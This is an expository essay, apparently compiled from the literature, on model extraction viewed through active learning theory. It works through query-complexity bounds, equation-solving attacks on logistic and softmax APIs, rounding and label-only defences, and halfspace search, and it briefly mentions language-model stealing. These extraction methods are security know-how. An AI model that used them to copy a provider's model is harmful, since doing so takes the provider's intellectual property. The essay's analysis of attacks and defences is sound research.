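# Active learning theory and query-complexity bounds as a test of resistance to model extraction

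## Stealing a model as learning from queries

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without being able to look inside it. Typically, a company trains a model, such as one that detects fraudulent card payments, keeps it on its own servers, and sells predictions through a programming interface (an API), often at a fixed price each. A customer who collects enough predictions can train a substitute on them, then stop paying or search the substitute for fraudulent payments that the original would miss. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2016. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts that many services at the time returned enough information with each answer for an outsider to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently.

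Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that asks how much data a learner needs, had taken up the same problem decades earlier, though not in the context of theft. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied a learner that has to identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. Her simplest question, the membership query, names one element and gets back yes or no. In her worked example, the unknown set consists of all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second, and a membership query asks whether the first hand wins in a particular pair. A call to the API is the same kind of query, with a payment in place of the hands and "fraudulent" in place of "wins". Theorems like hers establish how many questions a learner must ask. They might make it possible to prove that nobody can copy a given kind of model with fewer than a certain number of queries, which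 testing attacks could not establish.

### The extraction experiment

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack as a game with fixed rules, as cryptographers do when they define security. In the game, a server holds a secret function f\*, the target model, which comes from a publicly known set of functions F, the model class.

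1. The attacker receives a description of F (say, "logistic regression on 30 features") but no parameters.
2. The attacker sends an input x and gets back f\*(x). This can happen up to q times, and each new input may depend on the earlier answers.
3. The attacker hands in a function f̂. The attack succeeds if Err(f̂) ≤ ε, where Err is a measure of the distance between copy and target that everyone agreed on beforehand.

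An attacker carries out an ε-extraction of complexity q and confidence γ if

Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f\* in F,

where the probability is over the attacker's own random choices.

The definition requires success "for every f\*" because an attacker who happened to have one particular model already could hand it in without making a query, even though it would fail against the rest of the class. The definition counts queries and ignores computing time because providers charge by the query. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per online prediction. *Let Them Steal* (2026) sets up much the same game for language models, with a query budget and a final comparison of the copy and the original on held-out material.

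The assumption that F is public is often fair, since providers tend to advertise what sort of model they sell, but a learner that relies on it can fail badly when it is false.

### What counts as a copy, and what an answer gives away

The definition depends on the error measure Err, which can be chosen in several ways. The strictest option requires the copy to have the same coefficients as the target, with ε equal to zero. A linear classifier splits the input space with a flat boundary and labels each side. A common choice for such classifiers is the geometric error ‖w\* − w‖, the distance between the unit vectors that fix the direction of the two boundaries. For functions of n yes-or-no features, Err can be the share of all 2ⁿ possible inputs on which copy and target differ. Err can also measure disagreement on the inputs that real customers send. This is the error that matters commercially,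 but an attacker without any customer data cannot estimate it.

These measures can differ widely. A geometric error of 0.1 means an angle of about 0.1 radians between the two boundaries, so if inputs come evenly from all directions, copy and target disagree on about 3% of them. The same copy would be wrong on nearly all real inputs if they were concentrated between the boundaries, and on none if they all lay well outside that region. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that their experiments have this weakness because they use geometric error.

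*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes attackers by what they want. An attacker who wants free predictions cares about accuracy, meaning agreement with the truth, and would welcome a copy that corrects the target's mistakes. For someone preparing a further attack, the goal is fidelity, meaning agreement with the target, mistakes included. The extraction experiment usually measures fidelity, so a model could resist extraction at a very small ε and still lose its commercial value to a copy that differs from it mainly on inputs the model gets wrong.

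The answers vary as well. Under label-only access the target returns only its decision, which for a yes-or-no classifier is one bit per query. Commercial services have often returned more. In the survey of APIs by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Google and Microsoft attached confidence scores to their classifiers' answers, and for decision trees reported the leaf that an input reached. Language models usually return sampled text. Each word is a random draw from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may produce different answers, and a learner has to estimate the probabilities from repeated draws unless the provider reports them. A bound on the number of queries holds for the kind of answer assumed in its proof and can fail when the answers carry more information.

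### Learning with and without a choice of inputs

A passive learner receives randomly drawn inputs with their labels, while an active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually based on the labels it has already seen. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) distinguishes several forms of active learning. In pool-based learning, the learner starts with a large collection of real, unlabelled inputs and picks the ones whose labels seem most informative. In stream-based learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request each label. In query synthesis, the learner can create any input, even one unlike real data.

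Query synthesis has a poor reputation among people who label data by hand. Settles reports that when Baum and Lang tried it in 1992 with human labellers on handwritten characters, many of the synthesised images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. Angluin had anticipated a similar problem with simulated X-rays. The objection mostly disappears when a machine supplies the labels. Settles describes a laboratory robot that devised and ran its own yeast growth experiments, at a hundredth of the materials cost of randomly generated experiments.

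A prediction API will label any well-formed input, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues take query synthesis as the right model of an attacker who has no data. Query synthesis requires only access to the API, whereas pool-based learning also needs a pool of examples and passive learning needs a source of realistic ones. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly distinguishes data-based extraction, where the attacker has the training data or something like it, from data-free extraction, where the attacker generates queries and refines them using the target's outputs.

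### A threshold on a line

In the simplest useful example, the target model's only secret is a threshold w. Inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the target answers 1 when x ≥ w and 0 otherwise. A copy with threshold w′ disagrees with the target only on inputs between w and w′, so its error is the distance between the two thresholds. Suppose the attacker wants an error of at most ε = 0.001 with 95% confidence, which means a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

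A passive learner draws m random examples and returns the smallest input labeled 1. Its error exceeds ε = 0.001 only if all m examples miss the stretch of length 0.001 just above w, which happens with probability 0.999ᵐ, or about e^(−0.001m). This probability falls to δ = 0.05 when m reaches ln(1/δ)/ε = ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000.

Query synthesis allows binary search. The learner first asks about 0.5. If the answer is 1, the threshold is at or below 0.5; otherwise it is above. The learner then keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval. Ten answers shrink the interval to 1/1,024, which is less than 0.001, so any threshold inside it is accurate enough. The procedure is deterministic, so the number of queries does not depend on δ.

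A pool-based learner comes close to this. It draws the same 3,000 inputs as the passive learner, but without labels, then sorts them and uses binary search to find where the labels change. There are 3,001 possible places, so 12 labels are enough. Dasgupta uses this version in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* to show how an active learner can need exponentially fewer labels.

| Learner | Labels for ε = 0.001 | Labels for ε = 0.0001 |
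|---|---|---|
| Passive | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| Pool-based | 12 | 15 |
| Query synthesis | 10 | 14 |

Small refinements don't change the growth rates, which are 1/ε for the passive learner and log(1/ε) for the others. For instance, returning the midpoint of the remaining gap halves the number of queries the passive learner needs and saves the binary search one query. At Amazon's old price, the passive attack costs 30 cents and the binary search a tenth of a cent, so neither price would deter anybody. But both costs multiply for a model with thousands of parameters, and the growth rate then matters a great deal. Linear classifiers in many dimensions allow a similar exponential saving, but not all models do. Dasgupta shows that if the target function equals 1 on a short interval instead of everywhere above a threshold, even an active learner may need on the order of 1/ε labels.

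Intervals also show why it matters that the attacker knows the model class. Suppose the attacker believes the target is a threshold when it is an interval. Binary search will still finish after ten queries and return a threshold consistent with every answer, but that threshold may be wrong on a large part of the line. Equivalence queries, which Angluin considers alongside membership queries, would expose the error. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete hypothesis and gets back either "yes" or an input on which the hypothesis fails. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial API that answered such queries, but Angluin shows that random testing can replace them. The learner compares the hypothesis with the target on random inputs and treats any disagreement as the counterexample. By the calculation above, 3,000 agreements in a row rule out an error above 0.001 with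 95% confidence, so an attacker who doubts the class may use 300 times as many queries to check the copy as to make it.

### VC dimension and the cost of learning passively

Analyzing richer classes requires a measure of their flexibility, and the standard one is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every assignment of the labels 0 and 1 to those inputs, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

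Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals have dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Linear classifiers through the origin in k dimensions have dimension k, which equals their number of parameters, though the two numbers are not equal for every class.

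The VC dimension controls how many examples a passive learner needs. If the target really belongs to the class, any learner that returns a function consistent with its examples succeeds with a number of them of order

(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

as *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) sets out. With δ held fixed this is roughly (d/ε) · log(1/ε). In the other direction Ehrenfeucht et al., in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that in the worst case no passive learner can do better than order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The two expressions differ by a logarithm, and for a long time nobody knew which was right. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled it with a learner that attains the lower figure up to a constant.

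*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) explains that the logarithm is, in general, unavoidable for proper learners, which must return a function from the class itself. Learners that avoid it are improper and may return something else, such as a majority vote among several functions. This restriction on Hanneke's result does not matter to a customer who wants free predictions, because the copy need not belong to the provider's class.

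*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) gives a version of the formula with explicit constants, which guarantees success with (8d · log(13/ε) + 4 · log(2/δ))/ε examples. For the threshold at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is more than 90,000 examples, whereas the direct argument needed 3,000 and binary search needed 10. The guarantee is correct, but it has to cover every class of dimension 1 and every distribution of inputs, so it may be far too pessimistic for any particular class. This upper bound gives a learner a number of examples that is sufficient, but a provider who took it as the number of queries an attack requires would overestimate by a factor of about 30 for the simplest passive attacker and about 9,000 for one using binary search.

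The provider cannot rely on the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht et al. either, because it applies to learners that cannot choose their inputs. For learners that can, the VC dimension alone guarantees much less. To match the target on every point of a shattered set of size d, a learner must distinguish 2ᵈ possible labellings, which takes at least d queries with one-bit answers. This minimum is far below the passive figure of about d/ε, and the VC dimension does not determine where between the two the attack needing the fewest queries falls for a given class.

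### From learners to attacks, and from failed attacks to resistance

The extraction experiment has the same structure as the standard definition of learning by query synthesis. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that if a query-synthesis learner reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in F, after q(ε, δ) queries, then there is an ε-extraction attack on F with budget q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ. The attacker runs the learner, forwards each of its queries to the API, feeds the answers back, and submits whatever the learner outputs. The guarantee carries over because the class, error measure and number of queries are the same. A passive or pool-based learner converts just as easily if the attacker can get suitable inputs.

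The reduction carries over a bound that has already been proved. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites it in support of stealing neural networks through labels alone, with no data, but the reduction by itself gives no bound for such networks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left deep networks as an open problem, saying it is very hard to analyse how much a single answer narrows the set of possible networks.

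The correspondence also holds in reverse. An attack that meets the definition is a learner, so a lower bound for all learners applies to all attackers. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses this direction to question reported attacks. If attackers could copy complex models with about a thousand queries, as some papers report, then research on active learning should contain methods that need as few queries, but its results are less impressive. The paper suggests that much of the reported success comes from data the attacker already held. Settles's survey gives an example of the ordinary gains from active learning. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey reached 81% accuracy with 30 actively chosen labels, compared with 73% with 30 random ones.

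Set side by side, the claim that a class is open to extraction and the claim that it resists have different logical forms:

- Extractable with q queries: there is an attacker who, for every target in F, succeeds with probability at least γ.
- Resistant to q queries: for every attacker there is a target in F on which that attacker succeeds with probability below γ.

One algorithm with a proof is enough to show that a model can be extracted. Resistance is a claim about all algorithms, including those nobody has thought of yet, so no number of failed attacks can prove it. In two published cases, one method succeeded where others failed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that randomises a linear classifier's answers. The best query-synthesis learners failed against it, but a passive learner that averages labelled random inputs succeeded. Jagielski and Papernot found that retraining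 could not reproduce a neural network exactly, even with the provider's own data, architecture and training procedure, because training involves randomness that nobody controls. For small networks, however, a method that works out the weights directly succeeded.

Some proofs cover every possible attacker, and the threshold class gives a simple example. The target w is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the attacker is allowed eight queries. Once any coin tosses the attacker uses are fixed, eight yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2⁸ = 256 ways, so the attacker can produce at most 256 different copies. Each copy is within 0.001 of the target only if w falls in a particular interval of length at most 0.002, and together these intervals cover at most 0.512 of the line. Any attacker with eight queries therefore succeeds with probability at most 51.2%, well short of 95%, regardless of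 strategy or computing power. Binary search with the midpoint refinement succeeds with nine queries, so nine is exactly the number needed to extract a model in this class.

Drawing w at random also made the result stronger than the definition requires. Resistance as defined above requires only that each attacker fail on some target, which may differ between attackers and may be one that no provider would ever train. A provider wants to know whether the model it actually sells is resistant. No theorem can establish this for a single fixed function, because an attacker could already have that function built in. The nearest substitute is a proof that every attacker fails on a large share of the targets a provider might plausibly hold. Both this kind of result and the weaker kind are scarce. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many model classes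 the number of queries needed for complete extraction is still unstudied.

The counting argument for the threshold also depends on each answer being a single bit. If the provider returned the margin x − w along with the label, one query would reveal w exactly.

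## Linear and logistic regression: solving for the parameters

A linear regression model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each input feature by a coefficient and adding a constant, the intercept. With d features it computes

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

so its secret consists of d + 1 numbers. Each exact answer is a linear equation in those numbers, and d + 1 independent equations have exactly one solution. The simplest queries are an input of all zeros, which returns b, and inputs with a single 1 in position i, which return b + wᵢ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as a 0-extraction with complexity d + 1 and confidence 1, in other words an exact copy every time.

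Any d + 1 inputs are enough if the vectors (1, x) are linearly independent, which means that no answer follows from the others. Three points on a straight line break this condition because the answers at two of them determine the third. Random inputs from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability 1, so a passive learner also needs only d + 1 examples. Choosing the inputs therefore doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, although it reduced it greatly for the threshold. A customer who has sent d + 1 records that meet the condition through normal use can already compute the model.

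### Inverting a probability

Logistic regression sorts inputs into two classes. It computes the same weighted sum, z = b + w·x, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reversed this step. The log-odds of the returned probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals z, which gives a linear equation in the parameters. They called the method an equation-solving attack.

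Suppose the target has two features and the secret parameters b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.000 | b = −1.000 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.000 | b + w₁ = 1.000 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.500 | b + w₂ = −0.500 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5.

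The method works for any model whose answers can be converted into linear equations in its parameters. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that Reith and colleagues later used it on support vector regression, including a version that predicts with a quadratic function. Such a function is still linear in its coefficients if squares and products of features count as features, but with d original features it has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients to find, or 2,145 when d is 64. Decision trees need a different attack because their scores do not vary continuously with the input.

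### Why d answers are too few

An attacker needs at least d + 1 exact answers to recover the parameters. With d or fewer, there are more unknowns than equations, so some numbers a, v₁, …, v_d, not all zero, satisfy a + v·x = 0 at every queried input. For any t, the model with intercept b + ta and coefficients w + tv then gives the same answers as the target at those inputs, so infinitely many models fit equally well. In the example, the first two queries fix b and w₁ but leave w₂ free, so the probability at (0, 1) could still be anything between 0 and 1.

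Adapting the queries to earlier answers doesn't help, since every model in this family would give the same answers and so lead to the same queries. The proof also covers logistic regression, because the probability and z can each be computed from the other.

This lower bound holds for most targets as well as for the worst one. Suppose the provider's parameters are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. After d exact answers, the target's position along the direction those answers leave undetermined still follows the same distribution, and any guess falls within 0.001 of it with probability below 0.001. With one more query, the attacker recovers the parameters with certainty.

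### Several classes

Softmax regression extends the model to c classes. Each class i has its own intercept, coefficients and weighted sum zᵢ, and the model reports

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_c)).

A multiclass logistic regression with c classes and d features has c(d + 1) parameters. Tramèr and colleagues treated the equations obtained from queries as a non-linear system and fitted the parameters numerically, much as in ordinary training. They allowed about one query per parameter. One target, trained on census records, had 105 features, five classes and 530 parameters. With 530 queries, the copy gave the same label as the target on every tested input. With half as many, it agreed on more than 99.7% of them.

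A little algebra brings the number down further. The logarithm of a single probability is not enough, because, as *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) notes, it differs from zᵢ by an amount that changes from input to input. That amount is the same for all classes, however, so it cancels in a ratio:

ln(pᵢ/p_c) = zᵢ − z_c,

which is linear in x. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) uses d + 1 such equations to find the difference between the parameters of any two classes. One query returns all c probabilities, so the same d + 1 queries serve every pair. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the whole softmax layer, with one class's parameters set to zero. For the census model, 106 exact answers would have been enough.

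One class's parameters can be set to zero because, as *Complete or Sparse* (2026) explains, adding the same vector to every class's parameters leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, no attacker can recover the original parameters, but the copy answers every possible query exactly as the target does. The lower bound of d + 1 queries also holds here, since after d queries a single class's parameters can still be shifted along the undetermined direction without changing any of those d answers.

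The shortcut fails for one-versus-rest models, which train a separate yes-or-no model for each class and rescale the results to add up to 1, because their log-ratios aren't linear. Numerical fitting is still useful for these models.

The difference in the number of queries grows with the number of classes. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model that distinguished 40 people in images of 10,304 pixels. The model had 412,160 parameters, and 41,216 queries produced a copy whose probabilities were off by roughly 0.001. The log-ratio method would need about 10,300 exact answers. Tramèr and colleagues then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people from the training data. Reconstructing them with an earlier method that queried the target directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

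### The tests of 2016

Tramèr and colleagues first tried the attack on their own machines, against logistic regression models for six two-class data sets. Each extraction took d + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, an extraction would have cost less than ten cents.

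They then attacked Amazon's prediction service, which let customers query their models but not download them. They targeted models they had trained in their own accounts, and informed the affected companies in February 2016.

By default, Amazon's service turned each category into a separate yes-or-no feature and cut each numerical feature into bins, with a coefficient for every bin. An attacker who did not know the bin edges could not write down the equations. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by varying one feature at a time and searching for the points where the score changed. The service also accepted incomplete inputs and treated missing values as zero, so the researchers could send a single feature and get an equation with one unknown.

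| Data set | Amazon's processing | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | bins | 278 | $0.03 |
| Iris | bins | 644 | $0.07 |
| Digits | none | 650 | $0.07 |
| Adult (census) | bins and categories | 1,485 | $0.15 |

All four copies matched their targets on 100% of tested inputs, and the longest attack took two and a half minutes. The Digits model has ten classes and 64 features. Each class has one weight per feature and an intercept, so the attack's 650 queries amount to one per parameter. The log-ratio method would have needed only 65 queries.

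Amazon's documentation didn't fully describe the model class either. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the class, attempted an extraction under each guess, and checked each copy against the service's answers. An attacker can reuse the same answers for every guess, so a wrong guess takes computing time but no further queries. They concluded that Amazon used softmax, whereas BigML, another service, used one-versus-rest.

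Guessing the model class correctly helps an attacker considerably. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 5,300 queries to copy the 530-parameter census model, agreed with it on 99.5% of labels and gave probabilities that were off by about 0.01. A softmax regression, the same class as the original, had produced a better copy with a tenth of the queries.

The number of queries the attack needs also does not depend on the size of the training set. A provider that trains models cheaply and hopes to recover the expense through prediction fees can lose that income after d + 1 predictions.

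### Rounding the scores

A provider that wants to keep reporting scores can round them. In the worked example, rounding to two decimal places gives scores of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.38, and solving the equations gives about (−0.995, 1.989, 0.505) instead of (−1, 2, 0.5). This copy labels about 0.2% of inputs differently from the target if inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* also shows that in a two-class model, an error of at most B in the log-odds means an error of at most B/4 in the probabilities. Here B is about 0.0105 over the square, so the copy's probabilities are within 0.003 of the true ones, while the rounded scores can be off by 0.005.

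Rounding causes larger errors in the recovered log-odds when scores are extreme. A reported 0.99 can stand for any log-odds between 4.18 and 5.29, and 1.00 for anything higher. If the intercept were 4 and the first coefficient 2, the query (1, 0) would return 1.00, whose log-odds are infinite. The attacker would have to notice this and try another query, such as (−1, 0), which would return 0.88.

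Tramèr and colleagues repeated their softmax attacks with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals didn't affect the attacks, and BigML already reported five. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone.

Those experiments probably understate what an attacker can do, because their queries did not adapt to the rounding. An attacker could, for example, improve the results by sending more queries than there are unknowns. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which applies related algebra to a language model's scores, notes that the extra equations help recover values more precisely.

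A better method is to find the inputs at which the reported score jumps. The score changes from 0.73 to 0.74 where the true probability is 0.735, so the log-odds there are exactly ln(0.735/0.265), or about 1.020. Binary search along a line can locate the jump as accurately as the attacker likes, provided the service accepts finely graded inputs and always rounds in the same way. Repeating this for d + 1 independent points gives all the parameters and takes on the order of (d + 1) · log(1/ε) queries. Rounding therefore increases the number of queries the attack needs but does not limit its accuracy.

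Some of the extra queries are unavoidable, because a rounded answer carries only finitely many bits. A probability with two decimals has 101 possible values. Suppose each of the three parameters in the example may lie anywhere between −4 and 4, and the attacker wants all of them to within 0.005. Any one copy is then accurate enough only for targets inside a cube 0.01 wide, and it takes 512 million such cubes to fill the range. Four answers have at most 101⁴ possible combinations, or about 104 million, so any attacker limited to four queries must fail on almost four fifths of the possible targets. Succeeding on all of them takes at least five queries, compared with three if the answers are exact.

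Finite precision can also help the attacker. The lower bound of d + 1 queries applies when the parameters can be any real numbers. If the attacker knew that a linear regression model had three whole-number parameters between 0 and 999, a single exact answer would be enough to recover them. With b = 7, w₁ = 42 and w₂ = 915, the query (1,000, 1,000,000) returns 915,042,007, whose three-digit groups are w₂, w₁ and b in that order.

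### Withholding the scores

Reporting only the label amounts to rounding the probability to 0 or 1. Each label then gives the attacker an inequality, which shows which side of the boundary the input lies on, instead of an equation. The attacker therefore has no system of linear equations to solve.

The only remaining jump is at a probability of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero. Searching for it gives the attacker only equations of the form b + w·x = 0. These equations, with one label to show which side is which, determine the parameters only up to a common positive factor. The parameters (−1, 2, 0.5) and (−10, 20, 5) produce the same label for every input, so no number of labels can distinguish them, even though at (1, 0) the first model's probability is 0.73 and the second's is more than 0.9999.

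Withholding scores thus still lets an attacker search for the boundary. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, a label-only attack on the two-class models took about 2,050 queries on average, compared with 41 when scores were available. At Amazon's price, the label-only attack would have cost about 20 cents.

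## Linear classifiers that return only a label

A linear classifier that reports nothing but its decision answers +1 on one side of its boundary and −1 on the other. Learning theorists call the positive side a halfspace. With d features, the target computes

f(x) = sign(w\*·x),

where w\* is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. Since labels reveal nothing about the scale of the weights, the attacker only has to find a direction w with a geometric error ‖w\* − w‖ of at most ε.

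The formula has no intercept, but it also covers models that have one, such as logistic regression, by treating the intercept as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Customers cannot change that feature, but this hardly restricts an attacker. To learn the label of a point whose last coordinate is t instead of 1, the attacker divides the whole point by t, sends the result, and reverses the returned label if t is negative. This works for every t except zero, as long as the service accepts large values.

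### Searching one feature at a time

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies attackers who probe a classifier, such as spammers testing a filter. The attacker starts with one input the classifier labels positive and one it labels negative, then proceeds in four steps.

1. Change the features of the positive input, one at a time, to their values in the negative input. At some point the label flips, and the most recent change must have been to a feature with a non-zero weight. This takes at most d queries.
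2. Set that feature's weight to 1 or −1, depending on which way the label flipped. This just fixes the scale.
3. Use binary search on the same feature to bring the input almost exactly to the boundary, then move it one unit back into the negative side.
4. From there, vary each of the other features in turn until the label flips. If it flips after a distance t, the weight has magnitude 1/t.

The two-feature model of the previous section, with b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, illustrates the method. The input (1, 0) is positive and (0, 0) is negative, so the first feature has a positive weight, which the attacker sets to 1. Binary search finds the boundary at x₁ = 0.5. The attacker then moves one unit back from the boundary to (−0.5, 0) and increases x₂ until the label flips at x₂ = 4, which gives the second feature a weight of 1/4. The copy returns +1 when x₁ + 0.25x₂ is at least 0.5, which is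 the target's rule divided by two.

Lowd and Meek proved that the method finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε with polynomially many queries. Small weights take more queries because the attacker has to search farther. If a weight is a thousandth of the reference weight, the attacker has to search out to a distance of 1,000. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the total as order d · log(1/(aε)) queries, where a is the magnitude of the smallest weight when the weight vector has length 1.

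A spammer needs only a message that gets through the filter with as little change as possible, not a copy of the filter. If each feature change carries a penalty and the penalties add up, the spammer can minimize the total by changing only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty. Approximate weights are good enough to identify that feature.

The line searches require features that vary continuously. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, Lowd and Meek proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature ever affects the label, so no known method is fast in every case. But when all changes count equally, a spammer can still use a polynomial number of queries to find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. A proof that the weights are hard to learn would therefore not show that the filter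 is hard to evade.

### Cutting down the possible directions

Another approach is to track the version space, which is the set of weight vectors that agree with all the answers so far. At the start, it is the whole unit sphere. For each query x, the plane perpendicular to x divides the sphere in two, and the answer rules out one side. If the attacker always chooses x so that the plane divides the remaining area equally, each answer halves the version space, as binary search does with an interval on a line.

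The method is hard to carry out exactly because, after a few hundred queries in 64 dimensions, the version space is a patch with so many sides that computing its area is impractical. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replaced the patch with the largest ellipsoid consistent with the answers, which standard optimisation software can find quickly. Any plane through the ellipsoid's centre cuts it in half, but a series of badly chosen cuts can leave it very thin and still long. Its volume is then close to zero, although the directions at its two ends remain far apart. Their method therefore cuts across the longest axis.

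In simulations with d = 25, 50 and 75 dimensions, the geometric error after m queries was about e^(−m/2d), so reaching an error of ε took about 2d · ln(1/ε) queries. To reach an error of 10⁻⁴ in 25 dimensions, the method needed less than 3% of the queries used by a learner that cut through the centre of its current estimate in a random direction.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured those results but did not prove that the method always performs this well. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) proves a guarantee for a different method, designed for targets that sometimes give wrong answers. When all answers are correct, this method consists of d − 1 ordinary binary searches.

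Each search takes place on a circle. Suppose the target is w\* = (3, 4, 12)/13. The attacker first sends only inputs whose third feature is zero, so the labels depend only on the ratio of the first two weights. Each query halves the arc of possible directions until the attacker reaches (3, 4, 0)/5. The second search finds the combination of this vector and the third axis that gives the target, which is 5/13 of (3, 4, 0)/5 plus 12/13 of (0, 0, 1). Each additional feature requires one more search.

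A search accurate to ε′ takes log₂(π/ε′) queries, rounded up. Errors accumulate from one search to the next, and Chen and colleagues proved that the final error is at most 5(d − 1) times ε′. To guarantee a final error of at most 10⁻⁴ in 64 dimensions, each search must be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which takes 24 queries, or 1,512 for all 63 searches. In general, the number of queries is of order d · log(1/ε) when ε is small enough that the factor of 5(d − 1) has little effect on the logarithm.

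A passive learner needs on the order of d/ε examples, or hundreds of thousands in this case. Pool-based learners can achieve a similar exponential reduction, but most of the proofs assume that the inputs are spread almost uniformly. Gonen (2011) points out in *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* that this assumption rarely holds in practice. An attacker who can send any input does not need it, at least when success is measured by geometric error.

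### The fewest queries that could be enough

No method can improve much on these figures. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the proof to Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni, who in 2009 counted how many clearly different directions fit on a sphere.

If every two directions in a set are more than 2ε apart, no single copy can be within ε of two of them. An attacker who succeeds on every target must therefore return a different copy for each. As with the threshold, a deterministic attacker can return at most 2^q different copies after q answers, so the set has at most 2^q members.

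To see how large the set can be, keep adding directions until no more fit. Every point on the sphere is then within 2ε of some member, so patches of radius 2ε around the members cover the whole sphere. The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, and each patch takes up less than (2ε)^(d−1) of its area. There must therefore be at least (1/2ε)^(d−1) patches, which means

q ≥ (d − 1) · log₂(1/2ε).

For d = 64 and ε = 10⁻⁴ this is 63 × 12.29, or about 770 queries.

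Comparing areas directly gives a slightly higher figure. A copy is good enough only for targets within ε of it, and in 64 dimensions these make up a fraction of about ε⁶³/20 of the sphere. 2^q such patches could cover the whole sphere only if q is at least 842. If the target is drawn at random from all directions, the same calculation gives any attacker with 830 queries a success probability below 1 in 2,000, even if the attacker also makes random choices.

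A real model's weight vector doesn't point in a random direction, though. An attacker who trained a model on similar data might start with a geometric error of 0.1, and the same argument would then guarantee only that the attacker needs at least about 630 queries.

### A proven minimum of eight cents

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the ellipsoid method on a halfspace with 64 features that they had trained on images of handwritten digits. The method reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ after 900 queries, fewer than the roughly 1,180 expected from the simulations of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The computation never took more than two minutes.

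| 64 features, error 10⁻⁴ | Queries | Cost at $0.0001 each |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary, by counting directions | about 770 | $0.08 |
| Necessary, by comparing areas | 842 | $0.08 |
| Measured with the ellipsoid method | 900 | $0.09 |
| Sufficient, by binary searches on circles | 1,512 | $0.15 |

The measurement concerns a single model, while the lower bounds apply to attackers who must succeed on all or most targets, so some attacker might find this particular model with fewer queries. Even so, the gap between the lower and upper bounds is small. The lower bound could give a provider a mathematical proof that its classifier resists extraction, but the proof would guarantee only that a thief has to spend about eight cents. The upper bound shows that fifteen cents is always enough.

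The provider also cannot easily make the attack more expensive. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy requires at least 209 more queries, which cost two cents. At the same accuracy and price per query, the classifier would need about 750,000 features for the minimum cost to reach $1,000.

Equation solving needs about 65 exact scores to extract a model of this size, so returning only labels multiplies the number of queries by about 14. The increase comes from the required precision, because an error of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to about 13 bits per weight and a label supplies at most one bit.

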